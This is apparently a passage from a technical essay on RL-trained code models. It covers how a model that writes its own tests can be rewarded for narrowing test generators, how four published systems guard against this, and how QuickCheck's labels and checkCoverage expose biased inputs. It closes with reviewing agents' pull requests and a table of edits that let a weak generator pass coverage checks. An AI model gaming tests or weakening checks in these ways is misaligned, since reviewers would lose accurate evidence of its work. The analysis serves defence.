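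A model can find this shortcut by chance during training. Suppose c is 60% and the model makes 100 attempts, 50 with the original generator and 50 with a narrowed one. About 33 of the first 50 pass, and all of the second 50 do. Narrowed generators then account for about 60% of the rewarded attempts, so training makes them more common.

The gain from lowering p is proportional to 1 − c, so the incentive to lower it is strongest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. Once p reaches zero, the reward is 1 whatever the code does, so training no longer favors better code. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every attempt uses a fully narrowed generator, they all pass and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task.

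The formula assumes that every generated input is valid. In practice, some inputs are invalid and cause false alarms. A reward based only on passing increases whether the model repairs the generator by removing those inputs or hides a bug by removing valid ones that expose it.

### Credit for rejecting wrong code

A second reward, for the test itself, can oppose this incentive. The training system runs the model's test on a known-correct reference solution and on a known-incorrect program, which is much like a seeded bug. The test earns the reward if the reference solution passes and the incorrect program fails. Rewarding the test only for accepting the reference solution wouldn't help, because a generator that produced only the empty list could earn that reward every time.

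Let q be the share of generated inputs that expose the known wrong program, and w the weight of the new reward. If the reference always passes, the expected total is

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n + w[1 − (1 − q)^n]

Suppose first that the known bug and the model's own bug have the same trigger region, so q equals p. With w = 1, the original generator in the table now gets an average reward of 1.52, the biased one 1.24 and the narrowed one 1.00, which reverses their order. In general, narrowing raises the average reward only if w is below 1 − c, so any weight above 0.4 removes the incentive to narrow in this example.

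But the two bugs may have different triggers. If the known wrong program drops duplicates while the model's own program fails on long lists, `max_size=50` lowers p to zero and barely changes q. The narrowed generator then gets a reward of about 1.87, compared with 1.52 for the original. The extra credit therefore protects only against generators that hide bugs similar to the known ones.

Rewarding code coverage wouldn't close this gap, because tests can cover all of the faulty quicksort's code without using any input that contains duplicate values. Masud and colleagues list coverage as a supplementary signal for test generation and fuzzing.

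Four recent systems show how researchers handle these problems. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write generators and output checks for other models' programs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a tester on wrong programs that its current tests miss. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write fast programs, using tests from model-written generators.

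| System | What the model writes as a test | Narrowing | What the guard needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Generators and an output check | Guarded against, not observed | A correct and a wrong program for each problem |
| Xu and colleagues | One input and its expected output | Guarded against; tests were less useful without the full guard | A correct solution, and tests that identify wrong programs |
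| Li and colleagues | One input and its expected output | Safer inputs observed under some rewards | A correct solution and human-written tests |
| Chambon and colleagues | Generators only | Feared, not measured | Human solutions with verified labels, both correct and incorrect |

A model that writes one test case at a time has no generator to narrow, but it can fail in an equivalent way by choosing an input too easy to expose the bug.

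### Generators trained on known bugs

In Liu and colleagues' system, the model sees a programming problem and a program f that may be wrong. It writes up to five input generators, each returning one to four inputs, and a function that checks f's output. The training system also holds a correct program g, which the model doesn't see, and rewards each response as follows:

r = 1, if g passes the test and f fails it

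r = 0.1, if the test falls short of that, but all its inputs are valid and f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one of them

r = 0, otherwise

In the middle case, the generator earns some credit of its own because its inputs triggered the bug, even though the output check either missed the wrong answer or rejected a right one. A generator that avoids the inputs that trigger the bug earns nothing.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on successful tests from a larger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning. This table compares the model after each stage. A response "reaches" the bug if at least one input makes f and g differ, and "catches" it if g also passes the test and f fails.

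| Source of the wrong programs | Reaches the bug, before | Reaches the bug, after | Catches the bug, before | Catches the bug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (short Python tasks) | 78% | 84% | 63% | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 60% | 79% | 42% | 70% |
| Codeforces (contest problems) | 83% | 92% | 46% | 74% |
| LiveCodeBench, stronger coder | 34% | 51% | 16% | 37% |
| Codeforces, stronger coder | 59% | 67% | 25% | 38% |

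On every set, the generators reached more bugs after training than before, the opposite of what narrowing would produce. Some of the gain may come from a larger test budget, because the "before" figures count only the first five inputs of each response and the "after" figures count up to 20. Liu and colleagues also report that the generators' inputs were more varied than those of a model trained to write fixed input-output pairs (77% unique against 49%), but they don't compare variety before and after training.

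One part of the reward favours fewer test inputs, because the correct program has to pass every check and each additional input gives a faulty check another chance to reject it. The number of inputs per response fell during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the model learning how many tests work best.

Another of their experiments helps separate biased generators from narrowed ones. They asked the trained model for a single generator and ran it repeatedly with new random seeds. On the stronger coder's LiveCodeBench programs, one run reached the bug for 43% of responses, and 20 runs reached it for 52%. So in about nine responses out of 100, the generator could produce a bug-triggering input but usually didn't. In the remaining 48, it either couldn't produce one or did so too rarely to appear in 20 runs.

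This model tests other models' programs, so it earns no reward for missing a bug. The results support using this reward for a separate tester, but they don't show what would happen if the same model were also rewarded when its own code passed.

### Rewards that favour easy inputs

Xu and colleagues train their model to write tests in two stages. For an input I with expected output O, a correct solution C* and a wrong program C_wrong, the rewards are

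R₁ = 1 if C*(I) = O, and 0 otherwise

R₂ = 1 if C*(I) = O and C_wrong(I) ≠ O, and 0 otherwise

Both rewards also give zero to a test copied from the examples in the problem statement. The first stage teaches the model to predict outputs correctly, and the second also requires the test to expose a mistake. Starting with R₂ gave the smaller of the two models almost no reward for a long time, because its tests rarely met both conditions. Training therefore switches to R₂ once about 75% of the tests are correct.

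They warn that R₁ alone can encourage trivial tests, and a mathematical bound in the paper explains why such tests are of little use. Suppose the model has written N programs, at least one of them correct, and selects the one that passes the most of K independent tests. Let α be the probability that a test has the wrong expected output. Let δ be the probability that a test is correct and exposes a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to expose. If δ is greater than α, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

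(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

For 16 programs, bringing this limit below 5% takes 46 tests when the margin δ − α is 0.5 and 286 when it is 0.2. If every test is correct, δ equals p for the hardest bug, so when the tests never expose that bug, δ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

The measured effect is smaller but in the same direction. On TACO, a set of contest problems, Xu and colleagues selected among 16 programs using one public test, either alone or with the model's own tests. After training with R₁ only, adding the model's tests raised the share of problems solved from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, it rose from 36.3% to 39.4%. The second reward made the tests more useful, although this comparison doesn't directly measure how easy the inputs were.

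Li and colleagues did measure the inputs. Their reward is a weighted sum,

R = w_acc R_acc + w_attack R_attack + w_format R_format

where the terms reward a correct expected output, a correct test that the wrong program fails, and the required answer format. They also tried other combinations, and checked separately whether each input would expose the bug if someone supplied the right output for it:

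| What the reward favours | Expected output correct | Input exposes the bug | Correct test that catches the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, and inputs that expose the bug | 45% | 63% | 30% |
| Only correct tests that catch the bug | 68% | 48% | 30% |
| All three | 66% | 47% | 30% |

When only complete success earned the reward, the model chose inputs that exposed the bug 15 percentage points less often than under the first reward. Li and colleagues suggest that it learned a more conservative strategy, since bug-exposing inputs are often corner cases whose outputs are hard to predict. Of the four systems' results, this comes closest to observed narrowing. But the table compares different rewards and gives no figure for the untrained model, so it can't show that training made the inputs safer.

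The safer inputs came from training that rewarded catching bugs. Even with this reward, a model may avoid difficult inputs, because it loses the reward if its own expected output is wrong. Property-based tests reduce this pressure, since a property such as "the output is in order" can be checked on any list without predicting the exact output. The pressure returns if the property is wrong for unusual inputs and dropping those inputs is easier for the model than correcting the property.

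### Where the wrong programs come from

Liu and colleagues use a fixed collection with at most two wrong programs per problem, all from small models. Each wrong program passes the examples in the problem statement but fails at least one other test. The drop on the stronger coder's programs, from 70% to 37% on LiveCodeBench, suggests that this training doesn't fully prepare a tester for a better programmer's mistakes. Those programs also contain subtler bugs, which explain part of the drop.

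Xu and colleagues instead collect wrong programs from their model's recent attempts and discard older ones as training continues. This brings q closer to p in the formula above, because the known bugs resemble the mistakes the model currently makes.

To find faulty programs that their tester can't yet catch, Li and colleagues sample solutions to a problem from GPT-4o-mini, which they don't train, until one passes the tester's current test but fails the human-written tests. They use ordinary solutions rather than deliberately written bugs, which might teach the tester to recognize artificial faults. They found such a program in 17% of cases with up to 10 tries and in 24% with up to 30.

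With the harder programs, the share of tests that were correct and caught the bug rose from 34% to 37%, compared with 16% for an earlier system trained on fixed examples. But the share of inputs that could expose the bug rose by one to two percentage points in two training configurations and fell by about one point in a third, so much of the benefit seems to come from predicting outputs better rather than choosing better inputs.

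All three methods of collecting wrong programs depend on existing tests to identify them. A program whose bug those tests miss never enters the collection, so the tester gets no reward for learning to expose that bug. Chambon and colleagues examined 257 problems from a widely used contest dataset and found that the original tests for 81 of them let wrong programs through at a rate above 5%.

### Keeping the generator out of the coder's reach

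Xu and colleagues' model writes both programs and tests, which creates an incentive to narrow its test inputs. They remove this incentive by using tests from the dataset, never the model's own, to reward its programs during training. The model therefore can't get a higher reward for its code by choosing easier inputs.

The generated tests still help later, when the model selects among its own programs. On TACO, the larger model solves 24% of problems with a single attempt and 35% when it uses its own tests to choose among 16 attempts. This gain depends on training the model to write tests as well as programs. For the smaller model, selection with its own tests added about eight points after training on both, but less than one point after training on programs alone.

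Li and colleagues tried a different separation, using one model's tests to reward another model's programs. A coder trained with their trained tester solved more problems than coders trained with either of two weaker testers. The coder couldn't change the tests, but it could still learn to write programs whose mistakes the tester tends to miss.

Chambon and colleagues finish all their tests before reinforcement learning begins. Their process for each problem has four main steps:

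1. A model reads the problem and one correct human solution, then writes a Python class that generates inputs. The team samples ten such classes.
2. The system calls each class 15 times on a fixed schedule of edge cases, ordinary samples, and either small or large inputs.
3. Up to ten verified human solutions run on the inputs. The system keeps the set only if at least two solutions agree on all 15 outputs, which become the expected answers.
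4. Later filters remove unreliable tests, mislabelled solutions, and problems whose tests still let too many wrong solutions pass.

The model that writes the generators has had supervised training but no reinforcement learning. Chambon and colleagues chose this version to reduce the risk that the generators had "already collapsed toward a narrow reward-driven pattern". Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more alike, and ten nearly identical generators would be little better than one. The precaution is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare these generators with ones from a later version of the model, so it provides no evidence that the collapse would have happened.

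The agreement check in step 3 protects against invalid inputs but does little against easy ones. Supposedly correct solutions readily agree on an empty list, but they may disagree on a difficult input because one contains an undiscovered bug. The fixed schedule and the wrong human solutions in step 4 do more to keep the inputs varied and demanding.

The stronger tests had mixed effects. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 43.5% of the held-out problems when trained on the original tests and 46.9% when trained with the added tests. This gain may be partly because the held-out problems use tests generated by the same process as the added ones. On LiveCodeBench, with a ten-second limit, the model trained on the original tests did better, solving 44.2% of problems compared with 42.1%.

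Contest problems come with correct solutions and many wrong ones, but most software tasks don't. Liu et al. and Xu et al. both name the need for a correct solution during training as a limitation. Bug fixes in a project's history could supply some of the missing pairs of wrong and correct programs. The version before a fix is known to be wrong, and the version after it can serve as the reference for the behaviour the fix corrected.

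## Inserting into a sorted list: how labels revealed a biased filter in QuickCheck

Without known wrong programs to try a generator on, a tester can still look at the inputs it produces. Claessen and Hughes included tools for this in the first version of QuickCheck. Their example is a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, where the result should also be sorted:

```haskell
prop_Insert x xs = ordered xs ==> ordered (insert x xs)
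```

QuickCheck draws a number `x` and a random list `xs`. The condition before the arrow filters out any list that isn't sorted.

The property passed its tests. Claessen and Hughes then labelled the tests that used an empty list, and QuickCheck reported "OK, passed 100 tests (43% trivial)". In another run they counted the lists by length, and only 19 of the 100 had more than one element.

### Why most accepted lists are short

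A list of k distinct values can be in k! different orders, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Only one of them is ascending, so a random list of that length passes the filter with probability 1/k!. If the generator draws every length from 0 to 10 equally often, the share of accepted lists that have length k is

(1/k!) / (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/10!)

The sum in the denominator is about 2.718. The table compares the calculated shares with two real runs, one from Claessen and Hughes' paper and one from a lecture slide at Chalmers, the Swedish university where they worked:

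| List length | Generated | Chance of passing the filter | Accepted, calculated | Accepted, paper | Accepted, slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 100% | 36.8% | 49% | 46% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 100% | 36.8% | 32% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 50% | 18.4% | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 17% | 6.1% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 or more | 54.5% | below 1% | 0.37% | 1% | 0 |

More than half of the generated lists have at least five elements, but almost none of the accepted ones do. The test can still use a sorted list of any length up to ten, so the generator is biased rather than narrowed.

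Across all 300 lists, including those from the run with the "trivial" label, 46% were empty. That is even more than the calculated 37%, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Poor random numbers may have contributed. QuickCheck changed its source of random numbers in 2014 because the old one's numbers "aren't always random", according to its 2026 changelog.

Allowing longer lists would barely change the shares among accepted lists, because the filter would discard nearly all of the additional lists. With lengths from 0 to 10, QuickCheck needs about 405 draws to get 100 sorted lists. The roughly 305 discards are well below the default limit of 1,000, so it reports a normal pass.

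With QuickCheck's default sizes, where the maximum list length grows from 0 to 99, generating 100 sorted lists would mean discarding about 1,750 unsorted ones on average. QuickCheck's documentation shows a similar test that passed after 1,684 discards, presumably with a higher discard limit. With the default limit, the run would usually give up after about 75 tests, which is not a success according to QuickCheck's source code.

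It is useful that QuickCheck gives up when it discards too many tests, but a programmer or an agent can easily silence this warning by raising the discard limit or capping the lists at ten elements, and the test then passes with the same bias.

### What label, collect, classify and tabulate print

QuickCheck has four functions for describing the inputs of a test. None of them affects whether the test passes.

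| Function | What the tester attaches | What QuickCheck prints |
|---|---|---|
| `classify` | A name for every test that meets a condition | The share of tests with that name, such as "43% trivial" |
| `label` | A piece of text for each test | A table with the share of tests for each text |
| `collect` | A value for each test, such as the length of the list | The same kind of table, with the value as the label |
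| `tabulate` | Any number of values for each test, under a table name | The share of each value among all the values attached |

To get the lengths in the sorted-list example, a tester adds `collect (length xs)` after the arrow:

```haskell
prop_Insert x xs =
  ordered xs ==> collect (length xs) $ ordered (insert x xs)
```

The percentages from `tabulate` are easy to misread. QuickCheck's documentation demonstrates the function with a chatroom test that generates sequences of commands and discards invalid ones, such as those that send a message before logging in. In the sample output, 16% of the commands are log-outs, but the 100 accepted sequences contain only 68 commands, so at most 11 tests included a log-out. The `collect` table for the same run shows that 60% of the sequences are empty and only 5% have three or more commands. The example also raises the discard limit from 10 to 1,000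 per test.

Small or empty inputs at the top of a table, along with many discards, suggest that a filter is biasing the test. Narrowing is harder to see because `collect` prints only the values that occurred. The table on the Chalmers slide stops at length 4, and a generator that couldn't produce longer lists might give the same table. A run of 10,000 tests would distinguish the two, because about 37 of the filtered lists should have five or more elements and a generator capped at four would produce none.

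A tester can also name the missing inputs in advance, for example with `classify (length xs >= 5) "five or more"`. Since version 2.15 (2024), QuickCheck has printed 0% for a class that no test reached, which is easier to notice than a missing row.

Labels can also reveal bias when there is no filter. Another example in the documentation tests `delete`, which removes one copy of a number from a list. The number isn't in the list in 78% of the tests, and it occurs more than once in only 1%. If `delete` wrongly removed every copy, a run of 100 tests would often miss the bug.

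The tables leave out discarded inputs. According to its source code, QuickCheck counts labels from accepted tests only and reports discards as a single total. Chalmers course code for the sorted-list example puts `collect` before the filter, but the table still covers only sorted lists. To see what the filter removes, a tester has to run the same generator and label without the filter and compare the two tables.

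### Generating sorted lists directly

Claessen and Hughes' preferred repair is to replace the filter with a generator that produces only sorted lists. The Chalmers course code does this by sorting a random list:

```haskell
orderedList = do
  xs <- arbitrary
  return (sort xs)

prop_Insert x =
  forAll orderedList $ \xs ->
    collect (length xs) $ ordered (insert x xs)
```

Here `arbitrary` is QuickCheck's default generator, and `forAll` tells the property to use `orderedList` instead. The library now includes an `orderedList` of its own.

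The filter keeps only one of the k! possible orders of a list. Sorting turns all of them into the same valid list, so there are no discards and each length keeps its original share. For lengths from 0 to 10, the table becomes:

| List length | Share with the filter | Share with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
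| 5 or more | 0.37% | 54.5% |

Sorting the generated lists instead of filtering them raises their average length from one element to five. If a bug affects only lists of five or more elements, 100 filtered tests miss it 69% of the time, whereas 100 tests with sorting almost never do. If a bug needs ten elements, filtering yields a list long enough to trigger it about once in ten million accepted lists, compared with once in eleven with sorting.

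The repair matters less for simpler mistakes. Claessen and Hughes warn that it is easy to write a faulty `insert` that works on lists of at most one element. One such version compares the new number only with the first element and puts it just before or just after that element. It returns an unsorted result for about 10% of the accepted lists, so even the filtered test would almost certainly catch it.

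Claessen and Hughes also describe a worse case, from testing a unification algorithm. Unification looks for values of the variables in two expressions that make the expressions equal. Many of the properties applied only when unification succeeded, so a filter discarded the other pairs. Unification almost always succeeds if one expression is just a variable, and over 95% of the accepted tests were of this trivial kind. Every property passed, giving what they call a "false sense of security".

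They repaired the test by making each pair from one random expression, replacing different parts of it with variables. This reduced the share of trivial cases to 20–25%. They kept the filter because the new generator sometimes produced pairs that couldn't be unified. They found no bugs in the algorithm, so a badly biased test doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong.

New generators can introduce mistakes too. Claessen and Hughes report that the errors they found were split roughly evenly between generators, specifications and programs. A separate property can check that every list from `orderedList` is sorted, but it wouldn't detect a change in the distribution. For example, if a generator draws two digits, 18% of the pairs that pass the filter contain a repeated digit, compared with 10% if every pair is sorted instead. That difference could affect whether tests find a bug in how a function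 handles equal values.

Sorting is also an unusually simple way to make an input valid. Other generators make many random choices, each with a weight that affects the final distribution. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing these weights by hand as tedious and very difficult, and develops methods for setting them automatically. A programmer who adjusts them by hand should therefore rerun the labelled test after each change.

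### What labels can miss

In all these examples, QuickCheck printed the worrying percentages next to "OK". Labels don't affect the test result, so somebody has to read them and decide whether the distribution is acceptable. Claessen and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't make programmers do this and suggested that the tool might one day give a warning. QuickCheck later added `cover`, which warns when a label's share of the test cases falls below a required percentage, and `checkCoverage`, which can make the test fail.

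The tables also cover only the features that somebody chose to label. The sorted-list example in FsCheck, a similar library for F# and C#, labels insertions at the head and tail of the list. Under the assumptions used above, only about 10% of insertions in the filtered test fall between two existing elements, compared with 54% after the repair. The table of lengths doesn't show either figure, and neither set of labels shows how often the new number is already in the list.

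Nor do labels reveal a weak property. An `insert` that always returned an empty list would pass this test, however balanced the table.

### When the reader is reviewing an agent's pull request

Claessen and Hughes ran their own tests and saw the tables on their screens. Someone reviewing a pull request usually starts from the changed lines, which may include a call to `collect`. But QuickCheck prints the table only when the test runs, and one setting turns the printing off. To see the table, the reviewer has to find the output of an earlier run or run the test again.

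Humans often leave no recorded review on agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and humans' pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' requests had a recorded review, but agents alone had reviewed 58% of those. A human therefore left a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' requests, though maintainers may have read others without commenting.

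*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests spend less time in review and receive fewer comments, even per changed line. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The extra rounds may not mean closer inspection, since the paper also notes that human involvement often consists of steering the agent. None of these figures measures how often reviewers look at generated inputs, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

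A reviewer may also have no earlier table to compare with. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), pull requests written with agents include tests about as often as human ones (42.9% against 40.0%), but more often add new tests and less often change or delete existing ones. For a new test, the reviewer has to work out from the specification which inputs should appear.

If the agent also chose the labels, they may omit the same kinds of input that its generator does. A reviewer can avoid this by listing the important kinds of input from the specification before looking at the agent's table, then adding any missing labels and rerunning the test.

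Label names need checking as well, because QuickCheck accepts any text. An agent could attach the name "long lists" to every list with at least one element, and the table would look reassuring. QuickCheck's `labelledExamples` function finds an input for each label and shrinks it. For "long lists" it would probably show [0], which would make the mislabelling obvious.

Software could do some of this reading. QuickCheck returns its labels and tables as data as well as printing them, so a script can collect them for every pull request. Other libraries make this harder. Keles and colleagues found that most print their statistics mainly for human readers, and that Rust's version of QuickCheck and Racket's RackCheck don't report discards at all. *Ephyra* (2026) treats a generator as a distribution that reviewers adjust after seeing what the tests did. Its interfaces are still prototypes, and reviewers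 would still have to decide which inputs matter.

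## checkCoverage: turning a required share of inputs into a statistical test

With QuickCheck's `cover` function, a programmer can attach a minimum share to a label. With `checkCoverage`, they can make the test fail when the generator falls short of that share. The quicksort that loses duplicates shows what this adds. Below is a Haskell version of its test, which draws ten values from a million and requires 20% of the lists to contain a duplicate:

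```haskell
prop_Sort =
  forAll (vectorOf 10 (choose (0, 999999 :: Int))) $ \xs ->
    cover 20 (nub xs /= xs) "has a duplicate" $
      qsort xs == sort xs
```

The function `nub` removes repeated elements, so a list differs from its `nub` exactly when it contains a duplicate. This generator produces such a list only 0.0045% of the time, so the faulty function passes 100 tests in more than 99% of runs. With `cover` added, QuickCheck still reports a pass, but warns that 0% of the lists had a duplicate when the required share was 20%.

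If the programmer runs `quickCheck (checkCoverage prop_Sort)` instead, QuickCheck draws another 100 lists and then fails the test with the reason "Insufficient coverage". The message doesn't identify the bug, but the build stops, and a reviewer can see which inputs are missing.

### Why `cover` only prints a warning

According to QuickCheck's changelog, a shortfall in coverage made the property fail from version 2.8 (2015). Version 2.12 (2018) reduced this to a warning and introduced `checkCoverage`. QuickCheck's documentation illustrates the problem with an example in which a value must appear in 20% of tests. If it appears in 19 tests out of 100, the programmer may just have been unlucky.

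A test that failed whenever a run gave 19 or fewer labelled inputs would fail in 46% of runs for a generator with a true share of exactly 20%, and in one run out of ten for a generator with a true share of 25%. It would also pass a generator with a true share of only 15% in about one run out of ten, when that generator happened to give 20 or more labelled inputs.

### How `checkCoverage` decides

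QuickCheck keeps testing until the evidence is clear in one direction:

1. It counts the tests that passed, n, and how many of them carried the label. Discards don't count.
2. After 100, 200 and 400 tests, and after each further doubling, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the label's true share.
3. It accepts the coverage if the lower bound is at least the tolerance times the required share. With several requirements, all of them must meet this condition.
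4. Otherwise, it fails the test if the upper bound for any requirement is below the required share.
5. If neither condition holds, it continues to the next check.

An input that breaks the property still ends the run immediately. The bounds come from the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a true share from a sample. If p̂ is the observed share, they are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

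with the minus sign for the lower bound and the plus sign for the upper. The number z sets how cautious the bounds are, and it depends on a setting called certainty. The default certainty is 10⁹, which allows an error of one in a billion, and the default tolerance is 0.9. QuickCheck divides the billionth equally between the two ends of a normal distribution, which makes z about 6.11. A comment in the source code of QuickCheck 2.12 asks whether each bound should get the whole billionth. That would lower z to 6.00 and make little difference.

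The upper bound falls below a required share p exactly when the observed share is more than 6.11 standard errors below p, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Psychologists often use a threshold of about two standard errors.

For the 20% requirement on duplicates, the lower bound has to reach 18%. The table follows the million-value generator and the better one that draws from 0 to 99, assuming that 37% of the latter's lists contain a duplicate, as expected:

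| Generator | Tests | Lists with a duplicate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values from 0 to 99 | 100 | 37 | 15.1% | 66.0% | Continue |
| Ten values from 0 to 99 | 200 | 74 | 19.8% | 58.3% | Accept |
| Ten values from a million | 100 | 0 | 0% | 27.2% | Continue |
| Ten values from a million | 200 | 0 | 0% | 15.7% | Fail |

The 0-to-99 rows are for correct code. With the faulty quicksort, the 0-to-99 generator would expose the bug within the first few tests, long before the first coverage check. The faulty function therefore fails under both generators, because of a counterexample with this one and missing duplicates with the other.

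These defaults appear to be unchanged in the newest version of QuickCheck, 2.18.0.0 (February 2026). The documentation for version 2.15 (2024) states them, and the changelog lists no later change to the coverage check.

QuickCheck 2.15 fixed two faults in `checkCoverage`. Before then, the function ignored the number of tests the programmer had set, and QuickCheck stopped as soon as it accepted the coverage. Someone who asked for 10,000 tests could get only 100, so adding a coverage check could make a test weaker. In the newer source code, a run can't pass until it reaches the set number of tests, and QuickCheck makes an extra check at that point. The other fault could make a test fail if QuickCheck discarded an input at the wrong moment.

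The related function `coverTable` sets minimum shares for the values in a table made with `tabulate`. In the documentation's chatroom example, log-ins, log-outs and messages must each make up at least 25% of all commands. Log-outs made up 18% of the 111 commands generated, so QuickCheck printed a warning.

With `checkCoverage`, n is then the number of table entries, which can differ from the number of tests. The Wilson formula treats entries as independent, but commands in one sequence aren't, since a user has to log in before logging out. The real risk of error can therefore be higher than one in a billion. Misspelling the table's name leaves the table with no entries, so the formula divides zero by zero. Neither condition ever holds, and the run doesn't end unless something else stops it.

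### A label that never appears

A narrowed generator may never produce the labelled inputs at all. The observed share is then zero, and the upper bound simplifies to

z² / (n + z²)

With z² at about 37.3, the bound falls as follows:

| Tests | Upper bound with no labelled inputs | A requirement that first fails here |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.2% | 30% |
| 200 | 15.7% | 20% |
| 400 | 8.5% | 10% |
| 800 | 4.5% | 5% |
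| 1,600 | 2.3% | 3% |
| 3,200 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 6,400 | 0.58% | 1% |

For a small required share p, QuickCheck needs roughly 37/p tests to reject a generator that never produces the label, rounded up to the next point at which it checks coverage. About 3/p would be enough at 95% confidence, so the default certainty makes the test about twelve times as long. Some of this increase comes from the Wilson formula, since an exact calculation at the same certainty would need about 21/p.

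A low requirement is therefore slow to enforce. Suppose the function under test takes a tenth of a second to run. If a label required on 30% of inputs never appears, checkCoverage stops the build after ten seconds. If the label is required on only 1% of inputs, this takes almost 11 minutes. A programmer can avoid the wait by writing a separate generator for a rare kind of input and requiring that kind to make up a large share of the generator's output.

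### A fair coin and the price of certainty

In *Testing statistical properties*, a lecture on the method, Hughes uses `checkCoverage` to test whether a random true-or-false value is true at least 50% of the time. QuickCheck generates true and false with equal probability, so the test should pass. It passed in all four runs, but needed 6,400 tests in three runs and 3,200 in the other.

The cost is high because the true share sits exactly at the requirement. To accept it, QuickCheck has to establish that the share is at least 45%, and with a z of 6.11 it takes thousands of coin tosses to separate 50% from 45%. Hughes also shows how the cost varies with the requirement, using his own version of the check with exact probabilities instead of the Wilson formula:

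| Required share | Result for a fair coin | Tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Pass | 400 or 800 in 96% of cases |
| 50% | Pass | 3,200 or 6,400 in 97% of cases |
| 60% | Fail | 800 in the case shown |

Hughes justifies the strict default by asking how often a test may fail when there is no bug. He answers "Never in the lifetime of the project!" and explains in his notes that "'Flaky tests' get deleted!" Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Hughes points out that psychologists accept 95% confidence, but programmers rerun their tests constantly. Programmers can also easily get more data by having the computer generate more inputs.

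Suppose a project has 200 coverage checks and runs them ten times a day, and every generator sits exactly at its required share. With bounds at 95% confidence, one look at the data per run would wrongly reject about 2.5% of the generators, or about 50 a day. At the default certainty, even seven looks per run would give about one false failure in 400 years. Fewer false failures also give a coding agent less excuse to delete a check, because it could truthfully call a check flaky if it had failed for no reason twice that week.

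The one-in-a-billion figure is only nominal, though, because the Wilson formula relies on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when the required share is close to 0% or 100%. A generator that exactly meets a 95% requirement has about a one-in-two-million chance of failing the first check, which is a thousand times the intended risk but still small enough for most projects.

A programmer can change the settings with `checkCoverageWith`. The documentation suggests a certainty of 10⁶ for faster tests. With that setting, the fair coin would usually need 3,200 tosses or fewer.

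### Shares just below the requirement

The tolerance lets the test end. If it were 1 and the true share exactly equaled the requirement, neither bound might ever determine the result. With a tolerance of 0.9, every true share satisfies at least one of the two conditions once n is large enough. But shares between 90% and 100% of the requirement satisfy both, so which one QuickCheck reaches first depends on chance.

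The high certainty doesn't prevent intermittent failures when a generator's true share is in this band. With a 50% requirement and a true share of 47.5%, the test would fail in roughly one run in three, which is the kind of flakiness Hughes wants to avoid. Setting the requirement well below the share a good generator should produce makes such failures rare. For example, a fair coin with a 25% requirement passes after 100 or 200 tests in nearly every run.

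Hughes's lecture illustrates the band with a test of `frequency`, a QuickCheck function that chooses among alternatives according to weights. With weights of 6 and 3, it should choose the first alternative two-thirds of the time. Hughes planted a bug that treats every weight above 5 as 5. A statistical property with the usual tolerance of 0.9 failed after seven tests, and QuickCheck shrank the weights to [6, 3]. With those weights, the buggy version chooses the first alternative 62.5% of the time. This is between 60% and 66.7%, so the same weights might pass on another run. Raising the tolerance to 0.99 made the results much more consistent, and the weights shrank to [1, 6], but the tests became much slower.

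### Ways to pass without covering anything

`checkCoverage` only enforces the requirements that somebody wrote, in the form in which they reach QuickCheck. These edits would let a weak generator pass:

| Edit | Why the test still passes |
|---|---|
| Remove `checkCoverage` | A shortfall only prints a warning |
| Delete the `cover` line or lower its number | QuickCheck has a weaker requirement to enforce, or none |
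| Write `cover 0.2` to ask for 20% | The number is a percentage, so this asks for 0.2% |
| Loosen the tolerance to 0.1 | A generator with half the required share can pass |
| Loosen the label's condition | Easy inputs count towards the requirement |
| Move `cover` into a branch that never runs | QuickCheck never receives the requirement |
| Filter out inputs that have no label | Discards don't affect coverage |

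Some of these edits could easily be honest mistakes. A programmer used to writing probabilities as fractions might write `cover 0.2`, which requires only 0.2%, when they meant 20%. A generator that draws ten values from a thousand produces duplicates in only 4.4% of lists, so it would usually pass at the first check. With the requirement set to 20%, it would fail, usually after 400 tests.

An agent can lower a requirement only by editing or removing the original line, because QuickCheck keeps the larger percentage when two requirements share a label. A reviewer can therefore find that change in the diff, but a loosened condition is harder to spot. If the label "five or more" has the condition `length xs >= 1`, the label and the required percentage both look right. In the filtered sorted-list test, 63% of the lists have at least one element, so a 30% requirement would nearly always pass, even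 though only 0.37% of the lists have five or more.

A `cover` call in the wrong place is the least obvious of these faults. This version of the sorted-list test looks reasonable:

```haskell
prop_Insert x xs = ordered xs ==>
  if length xs >= 5
    then cover 30 True "five or more" (ordered (insert x xs))
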